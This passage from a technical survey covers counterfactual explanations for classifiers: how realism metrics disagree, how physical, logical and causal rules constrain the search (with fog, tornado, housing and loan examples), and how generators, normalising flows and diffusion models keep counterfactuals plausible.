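The measures disagree so much that the choice between them can decide which method looks most realistic. Kareem and colleagues tested five counterfactual methods on nine classifiers of digits and small photographs. They compared IM1, for which lower is better, with a score called "implausibility", for which higher is better despite the name, because it is calculated from an image's similarity to the target class. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01 for digits and −0.07 for photographs, where perfect agreement would be −1. Moran's I agreed somewhat better with implausibility, at 0.26 for digits and 0.17 for photographs, where perfect agreement would be +1.

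On both datasets, Van Looveren and Klaise's method had the best average IM1 and the worst Moran's I. They designed IM1 together with this method, whose search also uses an autoencoder, so its good IM1 is weak evidence of realism. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports more generally that researchers who introduce a method usually show it doing better on the metrics they selected.

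Furman and colleagues tried to make comparisons fairer by running 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits, classifiers and metrics. No method was best at everything. For example, CADEX made the smallest changes, but the changed inputs often fell in regions of low density. PPCEF reached high densities, but this may be partly because it uses a normalising flow in its search and the benchmark also measures density with a flow.

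A measure's name does not reliably indicate how it is calculated. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures "plausibility" as the average distance to the nearest training examples, while *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures it as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. In *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022), the formula for IM1 has the original class's autoencoder in the denominator, but the text describes that autoencoder as trained on all classes.

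Kareem and colleagues traced failed searches to time limits, overly restrictive settings, and bugs in the published code. One method failed on nearly every image for a network they had converted between software frameworks, but not for networks trained directly in the framework the method used. Success also depended on the target class. On images of digits, the PIECE method reached only 27% of the requested classes, but it reached at least one class for 79% of the images. A benchmark that tries one easy target per image could therefore make PIECE look almost three times as successful.

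The measures also don't match people's opinions well. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven automated metrics. Only one metric, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, correlated significantly with overall quality (0.31). The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value. The study used one counterfactual method and was large enough to detect only strong effects within each dataset. Its participants were also lay people, whose ratings may be a poor guide to physical possibility. Few people without training in meteorology, for example, would object to a dewpoint 1.3 °C above the temperature.

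## Physical laws and domain rules as constraints

A researcher who knows a rule can check an optimised input against it afterwards or build the rule into the search. For the fog classifier, the rule is D ≤ T, which limits the probability to 0.88. If the researcher still sets a target of 0.99, the result depends on how they impose the rule.

### Four ways to impose a rule

A soft penalty is an extra term in the loss that makes breaking the rule costly. For fog, the loss could be

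(p − 0.99)² + λ·max(D − T, 0)².

The second term is zero for possible air and grows with the square of the excess. Starting from T = 20 and D = 18, the search ends at these points:

| λ | T (°C) | D (°C) | Excess of D over T (°C) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.93 | 19.07 | 0.14 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 18.99 | 19.01 | 0.02 | 0.885 |
| 10 | 18.999 | 19.001 | 0.002 | 0.881 |

All three points slightly violate the rule. The squared penalty has zero slope at D = T, where the first term still pushes the input towards a higher probability, so raising λ shrinks the violation but never removes it. Penalising the excess itself instead of its square would remove the violation for any λ above about 0.046, because the lowest loss would then lie exactly at D = T.

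With projection, the search takes an ordinary step, then moves the input to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. When D exceeds T, that point has both values at their average, so T = 18.35, D = 19.65 becomes T = D = 19. The search then stays there, with p = 0.88. For a limit on one variable, such as a relative humidity of at most 100%, projection sets any value beyond the limit to the limit itself. With many interlocking rules, finding the nearest permitted point can be a hard problem.

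A change of variables can ensure that every input the search considers obeys the rule. Suppose we write D = T − e^u and search over T and u. Since e^u is always positive, no value of u gives supersaturated air. The logit becomes 2(1 − e^u), which no longer contains T, so the search leaves the temperature at 20 and raises the dewpoint towards 20. If we write T = D + e^u instead, the dewpoint stays at 18 and the temperature falls towards 18. Projection ended with both at 19. All three searches approach saturated air and a probability of 0.88, but the first seems to show that flipping the prediction takes more moisture, the second that it takes cooler air, and the third that it takes some of each. These differences come entirely from how the researcher wrote the rule, since the classifier is the same in all three.

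A search that adds and removes bonds freely can easily give a carbon atom five bonds, although neutral carbon forms at most four. Chemists avoid this by changing variables and searching over strings in SELFIES, a notation whose decoding rules turn any string of its symbols into a molecule with permitted numbers of bonds. The search can then swap symbols freely, though the resulting molecule may still be unstable or impossible to make.

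The fourth way is to generate only permitted inputs and run the classifier on each. This needs no gradient, so it also works for rules that have no smooth formula. For fog, one could try every pair of T and D in steps of half a degree with D ≤ T. The nearest pairs classified as fog are T = 19.5, D = 19 and T = 19, D = 18.5. Both are 1.1 °C from the seed, whereas the true boundary is 0.7 °C away. A finer grid would reduce this error, but trying every combination is impossible for a radar input of 49,152 numbers.

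Projection, a change of variables and a permitted set are all hard constraints. If optimisation under these constraints stops at 0.88, the classifier never gives physically possible air a higher probability. With a soft penalty, λ = 0.1 gives 0.907, which looks like a better result, and only a check of the dewpoint shows that the air is physically impossible.

### Bounds on synthetic storms

Lagerquist and colleagues used soft penalties for their tornado classifier. Its radar images come from GridRad, which merges data from weather radars across the contiguous United States onto one grid. Each image covers 48 by 48 km and the lowest 12 km of the atmosphere. The researchers rotated the images so that every storm moves to the right, because tornadoes usually form at the right rear of a storm. The classifier also takes soundings (vertical profiles of the air). Only 92 sites launch real soundings,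 twice a day, so the classifier's soundings come from the Rapid Refresh, a weather forecasting model. The labels come from the National Weather Service's tornado reports.

The training set has 170,562 examples from 2012 to 2015, of which 2.83% are tornadic. The researchers also made 17 shifted, rotated or noisy copies of each radar image. They used 85,056 examples from 2016 to 2018 to choose the settings and 158,781 from 2011 for the final test. The network passes the radar image and the sounding separately through three convolution layers, which detect local patterns, and three pooling layers, which reduce the resolution. Two more layers combine the results into one probability. In the test, the network gave a randomly chosen tornadic storm a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-tornadic one about 93% of the time.

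The loss for the constrained search has four terms:

J = (p − p*)² + λ₂‖X − X₀‖² + λₘ Σⱼ‖max(Xⱼᵐⁱⁿ − Xⱼ, 0)‖² + λₘ Σⱼ‖max(Xⱼ − Xⱼᵐᵃˣ, 0)‖²

The first term is the squared error on the probability. The second penalises the distance from the real storm X₀. The third and fourth penalise values of each variable j below its minimum or above its maximum. Lagerquist and colleagues set λ₂ to 1 and λₘ to 10, with seven bounds:

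| Variable | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reflectivity | 0 dBZ | none |
| Radar spectrum width | 0 m/s | none |
| Virtual potential temperature in the sounding | 0 K | none |
| Relative humidity in the sounding | 0% | 100% |
| Specific humidity in the sounding | 0 g/kg | 1,000 g/kg |

Virtual potential temperature is the temperature air would have at a standard pressure, adjusted for its moisture. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of air.

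In *Significance-tested and physically constrained interpretation of a deep-learning model for tornadoes*, Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues (2020) used this constrained search to lower the average probability for the hundred highest-scoring tornadic storms from 99.2% to 6.9%. The search weakened the storms' cores and rotating parts, and strengthened the radar signal around their edges, which made the storms less isolated. It also removed moisture from the lowest air and turned the low-level wind so that it changed less with height. Forecasters would expect all these changes to make a tornado less likely.

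Without the constraints, the search produced sharp jumps in temperature and dewpoint between neighbouring heights, which real soundings do not show, and fine-grained noise in the radar images. The constraints clearly helped, but the physical bounds were probably not the reason. None of the seven bounds compares one height with another, so a sounding whose temperature alternates by 10 °C from level to level could satisfy them all. The distance penalty is a more likely explanation, because real soundings have no such jumps and every jump moves the input further from X₀. Lagerquist and colleagues compared all the constraints with none, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the bounds from that of the distance penalty.

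Several of the bounds exclude almost nothing. The upper bound on specific humidity, 1,000 g/kg, would mean air made entirely of water vapour, while saturated air at 25 °C near sea level holds about 20 g/kg. The bound of 0 K excludes only temperatures below absolute zero. The minimum reflectivity isn't a physical limit, since the scale is logarithmic and weak echoes can have negative values. The two wind variables the network receives from the radar, rotation and divergence (air flowing outwards from a point), have no bounds.

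The penalty weights are also difficult to interpret. For a storm at p = 0.992, the first term of the loss can fall by at most 0.98. If the distance term added up the squared changes, as the formula implies, a total above 0.98 would leave the loss higher than at the start. Spread evenly over the 49,152 radar values, a total of 0.98 allows a change of only about 0.004 in each, measured in standard deviations if the search uses the network's standardised inputs. The synthetic storms are visibly weaker than the originals, so the calculation probably averaged the squares instead. Averaging would also weaken the bounds, because a single radar cell that broke a bound by a full unit would add less than 0.001 to the loss.

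Lagerquist and colleagues chose the weights through "extensive experimentation" and doubt that other values would give more realistic storms. They call even the constrained storms "not perfect", and in the paper they say the constraints are "not sufficient" for physically based results.

### Relations between fields

Bounds on single variables can't detect a broken relation, such as the hailstorm's warmer but thinner air layers. Geostrophic balance is a good example of what a relational rule can add. Well above the ground and away from the equator, the pressure force on large-scale winds roughly balances the Coriolis force, which is due to the Earth's rotation. The eastward wind u is then approximately

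u = −(g/f) ∂Z/∂y,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, y is the distance northwards, g is gravity and f is the Coriolis parameter, about 0.0001 per second at 43° latitude. If the surface drops by 60 m over 500 km towards the north, the balanced wind blows from the west at about 12 m/s.

A search might produce a map with this slope but with a wind of 12 m/s from the east. The heights and wind speed are ordinary, so the map would satisfy bounds on each variable, but it breaks the balance by 24 m/s. Adding the term λ‖u + (g/f) ∂Z/∂y‖² to the loss would penalise it. Because this term includes the slope, it also constrains height differences between neighbouring points. A difference of just 5 m over 50 km requires a wind of 10 m/s, so the search could no longer add fine-grained noise to the heights without a large penalty.

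The same rule would ruin the tornado classifier's results. Geostrophic balance holds when the ratio U/(fL) is small, where U is a typical wind speed, f is the Coriolis parameter and L is the size of the weather system. For a wind of 10 m/s and a system 1,000 km across, the ratio is 0.1. For a wind of 20 m/s in a storm 10 km across, it is 20, and the penalty would suppress the rotation that produces tornadoes. The penalty is better suited to classifiers of large-scale weather maps.

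Temperature, pressure and specific humidity determine relative humidity by definition, so the relationship holds at any scale. However, the search treated relative and specific humidity in the tornado classifier's sounding as separate variables. It could therefore combine a relative humidity of 50% with a specific humidity of 500 g/kg without breaking any of the seven bounds. Calculating relative humidity from the other variables would rule this out, and the 100% limit on relative humidity would then also keep specific humidity within realistic values.

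One could penalise jumps in the soundings where virtual potential temperature falls sharply with height, because such air is unstable and quickly overturns. This penalty would not apply to the opposite jumps, where warm air lies just above cold air. Those occur in the real atmosphere, so a rule against them would need a carefully chosen limit.

### Logical rules and permitted moves

Data about houses or people rarely obey an equation, so researchers use logical rules instead. Asael and colleagues use "denial constraints", which forbid certain combinations of values. In their method, DiCE proposes a counterfactual, and a solver projects it onto the nearest row that breaks no rule. If the classifier still gives the projected row the new class, the method keeps it. Otherwise, DiCE starts again from that row.

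One example is a Manhattan flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet, which a classifier values below $1 million. DiCE enlarges it to 1,750 square feet, which flips the prediction. But this breaks the rule involving the 704-square-foot Brooklyn flat, so projection cuts the area to 704 square feet, and the prediction flips back. The next round produces a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, which satisfies the rules and is valued above $1 million.

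A one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is hardly more realistic than a large flat with one bathroom. The extra bathrooms result from the rule, which limits a flat's size only by comparison with flats that have more bedrooms and more bathrooms, so adding bathrooms loosens the limit. Changing the area alone was enough to change the classifier's prediction, but a reader of the final counterfactual would probably conclude that bathrooms mattered too.

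Asael and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any permitted row exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. On the census data, their largest problem, the basic method took 18,871 seconds to generate counterfactuals for one person, and shortcuts reduced this to about 300 seconds. The permitted counterfactuals were less than 10% further from the original than DiCE's on two datasets and about 31% further on the census data. On the New York housing data they were 36% to 45% closer, because DiCE had moved much further than necessary. These averages come from only ten cases per dataset.

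Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, search only within a permitted set. Their classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from age, sex, education, occupation and weekly hours. Age and sex must stay the same. Education can move by one level, hours can change by 5 or 10, and occupation can change only along a short list of permitted moves. The search tries changes to one variable first, then to more. The table compares it with two methods that ignore the rules, on 1,000 people:

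| Method | People whose prediction it flipped | Counterfactuals that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% |

The 100% is guaranteed by construction, as Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge, so they also ran a random search inside the permitted set on 200 people. It flipped 29.5% of predictions, exactly as many as PACE, and changed the same number of variables on average. The benefit came from the rules, not the more elaborate search. This is unsurprising when the permitted set is small. Random search had 500 tries, and in a related test a typical person had only about 57 permitted alternatives.

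In that related test, the researchers gradually loosened the rules and compared an exhaustive search with 80 random tries:

| Average number of permitted alternatives | Flipped by exhaustive search | Flipped by random search |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 330 | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| 703 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 925 | 82.7% | 76.0% |

A systematic search becomes useful as the set grows. But the rules matter far more than the search here, since loosening them raised the success rate from 24.0% to 82.7%. For most of the people with no counterfactual under the original rules, the classifier would have changed its prediction after a few more permitted steps. Unlike the failure to reach 0.99 with fog, which was due to physics, these failures are due to a list of career moves written by a person.

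Iakovets and colleagues also measured realism without using their rules, by calculating how far the counterfactuals were from their five nearest training examples. The average distance was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for an unconstrained search. This suggests that the rules make the results more realistic, although any method that takes only small steps from a real person is likely to stay near the data.

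### Rules about causes

A counterfactual can satisfy every rule that checks one row at a time and still be impossible to reach. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the example of advice to get a master's degree with no change in age. The result looks likely under the data because plenty of people of that age have master's degrees, but this person could not earn one without ageing, since studying takes years. Mahajan et al. argue that data alone cannot supply a rule such as "earning a degree requires an increase in age".

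This conflicts with PACE, which fixes age but lets education rise by a level, so every PACE counterfactual that adds a degree breaks Mahajan and colleagues' rule. PACE's rules also allow a person with a master's degree to go back to a bachelor's. A counterfactual can therefore get a plausibility score of 100% and still be impossible, because the score only measures agreement with the listed rules.

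Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* that ignoring how one input affects another can also make advice too demanding. In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so she is $25,000 short. If her balance stays the same, she needs a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, and a salary of $85,000 is enough.

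Moving a rice field 100 m uphill cools it by about 1 °C on average. A counterfactual that changes only the altitude may therefore fail, because the lower temperature can undo the effect on the predicted yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to give the promised prediction only if the changed variables don't affect other inputs.

Their remedy is a search over actions instead of inputs. The causal equations then calculate all the other variables, much as the formula D = T − e^u calculated the dewpoint. Mahajan and colleagues use a soft penalty. For each variable with known causes, they replace the distance from its original value with the distance from the value that its causes predict. The two approaches can give different advice. For the loan applicant, the predicted balance is 30% of her salary, assuming that individual differences average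 out to zero:

| Treatment of the balance | Salary needed | Balance at that salary |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Predicted from salary (Mahajan and colleagues, fully enforced) | $90,000 | $27,000 |
| Current balance plus 30% of the rise (Karimi and colleagues) | $85,000 | $28,000 |

The applicant currently has $2,500 more than her salary predicts. Karimi and colleagues' method keeps this difference, while the penalty pulls her balance back to the average. Keeping it seems better for advice to an individual, since her existing savings will not disappear when her salary rises.

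Karimi and colleagues' method requires the complete causal equations and no hidden common causes, which are strong assumptions. If the equations are wrong and people save only 10% of a rise, the applicant who follows the advice and earns $85,000 will be $10,000 short of the required total, and the bank will refuse her again. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the causal equations as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. Mahajan and colleagues' penalty also works with partial knowledge, such as the rule that age cannot fall or that a person who gains education must also get older.

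### Who supplies the rules

Rules can come from physics, experts, users or the data. Sanderson and colleagues let the user fix some variables, restrict others to a range, or allow changes in only one direction. If the user sets no ranges, the method uses the minimum and maximum in the data as limits, which would exclude a record-breaking dewpoint. A separate soft penalty encourages the numbers that encode a category to add up to 1, but it doesn't rule out mixtures such as half married and half single.

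When nobody can write the rules down, Mahajan and colleagues suggest asking users to label proposed changes as feasible or infeasible and training a generative model on the labels. The model can capture personal limits, such as a family's inability to move to another city, but its physical accuracy depends on what the users know.

DANCE, a method by Bobek and colleagues, combines expert knowledge with data in a graph whose arrows link variables that depend on each other. Experts can fix some of the arrows, and an algorithm learns the others. The linear version predicts each variable from those that point to it, and the penalty is the average squared difference between the actual and predicted values. Another version uses conditional probabilities and can express rules such as "a man cannot be pregnant".

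The linear version would work badly for the fog classifier because D ≤ T sets a limit on the dewpoint, not its typical value. Suppose the dewpoint averages 5 °C below the temperature, and the graph predicts exactly that. Air with a dewpoint 12 °C below the temperature differs from the prediction by 7 °C, while air with a dewpoint 1 °C above the temperature differs by 6 °C. The penalty would therefore be larger for common dry air than for impossible supersaturated air.

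Bobek and colleagues tested DANCE on 140 datasets, with graphs learned entirely from the data. Adding the penalty improved plausibility by about 20% and lowered the classifier's probability for the wanted class by about 10%. The counterfactuals also changed more variables, because a change to one variable required changes to those that depend on it. But plausibility here means agreement with the learned graph, which is also what the method optimises, so the 20% gain is weak evidence that the counterfactuals are more realistic.

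Marketing experts supplied the graph for a practical test on email campaigns. A classifier had labelled 5,000 campaigns as poor, and DANCE found at least one successful change for 65% of them, most commonly a different sending time. For one cosmetics campaign, it recommended removing percentages and emojis from the subject line and sending the message at 8:00 instead of 11:00. An expert considered this sensible. However, the classifier was right only 67% of the time, and Bobek and colleagues do not report whether any altered campaign attracted more readers.

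They warn that a missing arrow can let implausible results through, while a false one can exclude valid results. In the fog example, the rule D ≤ T + 2 would let the search reach a probability of 0.998 with physically impossible air. The rule D ≤ T − 1.5 would cap the probability at 0.27, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier never predicts fog in physically possible air.

Asael and colleagues consider their rules safe from the first kind of error because, they argue, automatic mining can find every rule the data obey, and unnecessary rules only shrink the permitted set and never admit an invalid result. This is true only for rules that their notation can express. The notation compares a value with a constant, or with the same variable in another row, so it can't compare dewpoint (D) with temperature (T) in a single row. Approximating that comparison would take a long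 series of rules such as "not both T < 19 and D ≥ 19". Even with one rule for every whole degree, a temperature of 19.1 °C and a dewpoint of 19.9 °C would still pass.

They also used only some of the mined rules. Mining the census data produced 2,566 rules, and they kept a random sample of 200 to limit the problem to a size the solver could handle. Their counterfactuals for that dataset satisfied all 200 but may well have violated some of the other 2,366.

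## Learned models of the data as constraints

Nobody can write a complete list of rules that separate photographs of bell peppers from all other grids of pixels. For data like these, researchers have instead used general preferences, such as smoothness, and models trained on real examples.

### Hand-made preferences for images

An unconstrained search for a class extreme often produces very large values and fine-grained noise. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, list several preferences that earlier researchers had added to the objective to get more natural images. The two neighbouring radar cells a and b, which have equal values in every real storm, show what two of them do. For a classifier with the logit 2a − b, a penalty on large values gives the objective

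2a − b − λ(a² + b²).

Its maximum is at a = 10, b = −5 when λ = 0.1, and at a = 1, b = −0.5 when λ = 1. The larger penalty moves both values closer to zero, but b is still minus half of a, which no storm can produce. If we keep λ at 0.1 and also subtract a smoothness penalty of 10(a − b)², the maximum moves to a = 2.54, b = 2.46, where the cells are almost equal.

Penalising squared differences also discourages real edges, such as the side of a pepper. Total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, penalises edges less heavily. One jump of 10 adds as much to the penalty as ten jumps of 1, whereas with squares it would add ten times as much. Penalising total variation therefore removes static but leaves some sharp edges.

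Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each optimisation step, which removes patterns that only affect the prediction in one exact position. If a classifier's weights form a checkerboard, a shift of one pixel reverses the sign of the gradient, so the steps cancel on average.

Other methods control the image's frequencies, meaning how finely its patterns repeat. Blurring the image between steps removes fine patterns, both noise and real detail such as fur. Olah and colleagues instead searched over the image's frequency components, rescaled so that fine patterns no longer dominate each step, which makes noise less likely but still possible.

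These preferences contain no information about peppers, so an image can satisfy all of them and still show nothing recognisable.

### Searching a generator's hidden code

A generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers, the hidden code z, into an image. Nguyen and colleagues searched over this code instead of the pixels. Their objective was

maximise Φ(G(z)) − λ‖z‖,

where Φ is the classifier's logit or the activation of a hidden unit. The gradient goes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Both networks keep their weights, and every result is an output of the generator.

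Suppose a generator for the two radar cells has learned G(z) = (z, z). The logit 2a − b then becomes z, and the search can no longer give the cells different values. It can still raise both to five standard deviations above average, so it also needs to favour typical values of the code z.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, DGN-AM, used a generator that reconstructs photographs from the 4,096 numbers in a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The generator was trained to match each photograph's pixels and features, and to fool a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Keeping each of the 4,096 numbers between zero and three standard deviations during the search substantially improved the images.

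Codes from the later layer produced whole objects, while codes from earlier layers produced repeated fragments, probably because each number described only a small part of the image. The same generator, trained on ImageNet, worked well for an AlexNet that classified scenes, but the images got worse for networks with other designs, such as ResNet. A poor image may therefore be due to a mismatch between the generator and the classifier.

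DGN-AM also produced very similar images for each class. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept returning a close-up of the plant on a green background. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues tried to add variety with a learned model of the codes. They treat the search as a way of raising

log p(x) + log p(y | x),

which is the logarithm of the joint probability of image and class. In this reading, the penalty on large values amounts to assuming that the data follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

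The result depends heavily on the relative weight of the two terms. If z in the radar example follows a standard normal distribution, log p(z) is −z²/2 plus a constant, and the sum of the two terms is highest at z = 0.40, where the classifier gives a probability of only 0.60. Multiplying the classifier's term by 10 moves the maximum to z = 1.63 and raises the probability to 0.84. In one version of their method, Nguyen and colleagues gave the classifier's step a coefficient 100,000 times that of the learned prior's step. They had found that separate weights worked better, but with weights this unequal the results are not representative samples of the data.

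The learned prior was a denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove added noise from its input. Such a network does not calculate p(x), but it does approximate the gradient:

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise used in training. If a denoiser trained on real storms receives the impossible pair (2, −1), it returns roughly (0.5, 0.5). The difference between output and input, (−1.5, 1.5), is the direction back to the data.

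This approach modelled the images poorly and explored them slowly when applied directly to pixels. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results by combining the generator with the network that supplied the codes and using the pair as an autoencoder.

### Autoencoders and normalising flows

A counterfactual starts from a real input, so the search needs that input's code. An autoencoder provides one, because it has an encoder E that turns inputs into codes as well as a decoder G that turns codes back into inputs. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is also trained so that its codes follow a simple distribution, usually a normal one. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give the usual objective as

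minimise ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ·c(x, G(z)),

where ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the target y′, and c is the cost of moving away from the original x. They warn that the search can still reach codes that are very unlikely under the simple distribution. The decoder has had little training on such codes, so the search can exploit it in much the same way as it exploits a classifier.

An autoencoder also loses detail, so G(E(x)) is usually a slightly blurred version of x, and the counterfactual may differ from the original before the search has changed anything. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce examples that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, tend to produce sharper images. However, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, GANs are unstable to train and may produce only a few kinds of example. Some GAN methods are also impractical for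 many classes. *CounterFlow* describes one, C3LT, that needs a separate set of models for each pair of classes, which would mean 499,500 sets for ImageNet.

Unlike a GAN or VAE, a normalising flow T, which turns a simple variable z into data x, gives an exact value for its own density. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives the formula

p(x) = p(z)·|det J_T(z)|⁻¹,

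where the determinant measures how much T stretches the space around z. If x = 2z in one dimension, for example, the values are spread twice as widely and the density halves. The search can then add log p(x) to its objective directly.

A flow's steps must be reversible, which makes flows less flexible than GANs and VAEs. For example, a flow that starts from a normal distribution has to turn a solid blob into the ring of winds that always blow at 10 m/s, so it leaves some density in the middle, where the air is calm. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) found this kind of failure in a dataset with a hole. The flow represented the hole poorly, and searches passed straight through it. A VAE avoided the problem by using a distance measure that made paths through empty regions longer.

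Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, combine the two kinds of model in a method called PLACE. An autoencoder turns an image into a code, and a flow estimates how likely each code is for the target class. The search changes the code to reduce a weighted sum of four terms:

- the amount by which the target class's probability falls short of a value slightly above 0.5;
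- the distance between the new code and the original one;
- minus the log density of the new code under the flow;
- LPIPS, a measure of how different the two images look, based on a pretrained network's features.

One experiment compared PLACE with two other methods that search an autoencoder's codes, using photographs of faces that a classifier labels as smiling or not smiling. All three methods flipped every prediction.

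| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Log density (higher is better) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITY | 0.244 | 105 | −2,210 | 10,424 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 443 | −1,909 | 4,269 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124 | −1,951 | 7,526 |

Lenkiewicz and colleagues emphasise PLACE's improved log density. PLACE had the highest log density on handwritten digits, but REVISE scored higher on faces, even though its images were by far the worst on the other two measures. One likely reason is that the flow scores the code rather than the image, so the score does not fall if the decoder turns a likely code into a bad picture. PLACE also searches for a high score under the same flow that is then used to evaluate it.

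A flow can also model agreement between classifiers. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow on how much an ensemble of classifiers agrees about each example. The user can then choose how much the classifiers should agree on a counterfactual, without retraining the flow. This should reduce the effect of a single classifier's quirks, but not of errors the whole ensemble shares.

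### One guided denoising step

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. After t steps of this process, an image x₀ has become

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and removes a little of it at a time.

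Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add the classifier to this process. Leaving out some rescaling, one step of their method, DVCE, runs:

1. Predict the noise ε̂ in the current image x_t.
2. Use it to estimate the clean image: x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε̂)/√ᾱ_t.
3. Run the classifier on x̂₀. Calculate the gradient g, with respect to x_t, of the target class's log probability minus a penalty on the distance between x̂₀ and the original photograph.
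4. Calculate the mean μ from which the model would normally draw the next image, and move it to μ + Σg, where Σ is the variance of that draw.
5. Draw the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} from a normal distribution with the new mean and variance Σ.

For a pixel with x_t = 0.9, ᾱ_t = 0.25 and ε̂ = 0.4, the estimated clean value is (0.9 − 0.346)/0.5 = 1.11. If the noise schedule gives Σ = 0.02, the ordinary mean for the next step is 0.90. A classifier gradient of 5 moves the mean to 0.90 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.00, and the random draw then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. The classifier has only a small influence on each step, and the diffusion model can use later steps to correct unnatural changes.

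Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, set out the probabilistic basis for this kind of guidance:

∇log p(x_t | y) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(y | x_t).

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and the classifier the second, so this is the same sum as in Plug & Play Generative Networks, applied at every noise level.

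### Diffusion counterfactuals

Most classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so their gradients on such images are unreliable. DiME, an early diffusion method for counterfactuals, therefore denoises the image completely before each use of the classifier. If the search starts 60 steps from a clean image, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. The one-step estimate in DVCE runs the denoiser only once per step, but it is less accurate on very noisy images.

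DVCE stays close to the original photograph by adding only half of the full noise sequence and denoising from there. But Augustin and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers still produced tiny changes much like adversarial examples. They fixed this by adding a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks. DVCE follows this robust classifier's gradient if it lies within a chosen angle of the original classifier's gradient, and otherwise projects it onto the edge of the cone defined by that angle. If the chosen angle is below 90°, a small step still raises the original classifier's score.

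*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the two gradients for 100 images and found that they were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so the robust classifier substantially influences what appears in the picture.

ACE begins with an ordinary adversarial attack, then uses a diffusion model to turn the result into a realistic image. This resembles projection onto a permitted set, with a learned denoiser in place of explicit rules. *FiRe* (2026) credits ACE with more meaningful changes than a plain attack, but not with solving the problem of DiME's heavy computation.

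Realistic changes can still be hard to interpret if they affect the whole image. In an example from Sobieski and colleagues, a counterfactual turned a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird. It changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so it was unclear which changes had affected the prediction. Their method, RCSB, allows changes only inside a chosen region, such as the head, and fills in that region with a generative model guided by the classifier. The user can choose the region or use an attribution method to select the grid squares that matter most to the prediction.

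The rest of the image stays fixed, which is a hard constraint. Sobieski and colleagues report Fréchet distances up to four times better than those of earlier methods. Unchanged pixels improve this measure automatically, but the distances were still up to three times better when the comparison used photographs other than the originals.

A fixed region can be too restrictive, because a smile affects the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) chooses the region again at every step, from the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest classifier gradients. It also replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a one-step estimate, and the paper reports a speedup of more than 30 times over its baseline. This roughly matches the 30.5-fold reduction in denoising steps, from 1,830 to 60.

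Other recent methods try to avoid helper classifiers. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) select an important region, remove parts of the classifier's adversarial gradient and use a diffusion model to make the result realistic. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the classifier into the diffusion model, along with named concepts that users can switch on and off. The concepts should make the changes easier to understand, but the method seems better suited to designing a new classifier than to explaining an existing one.

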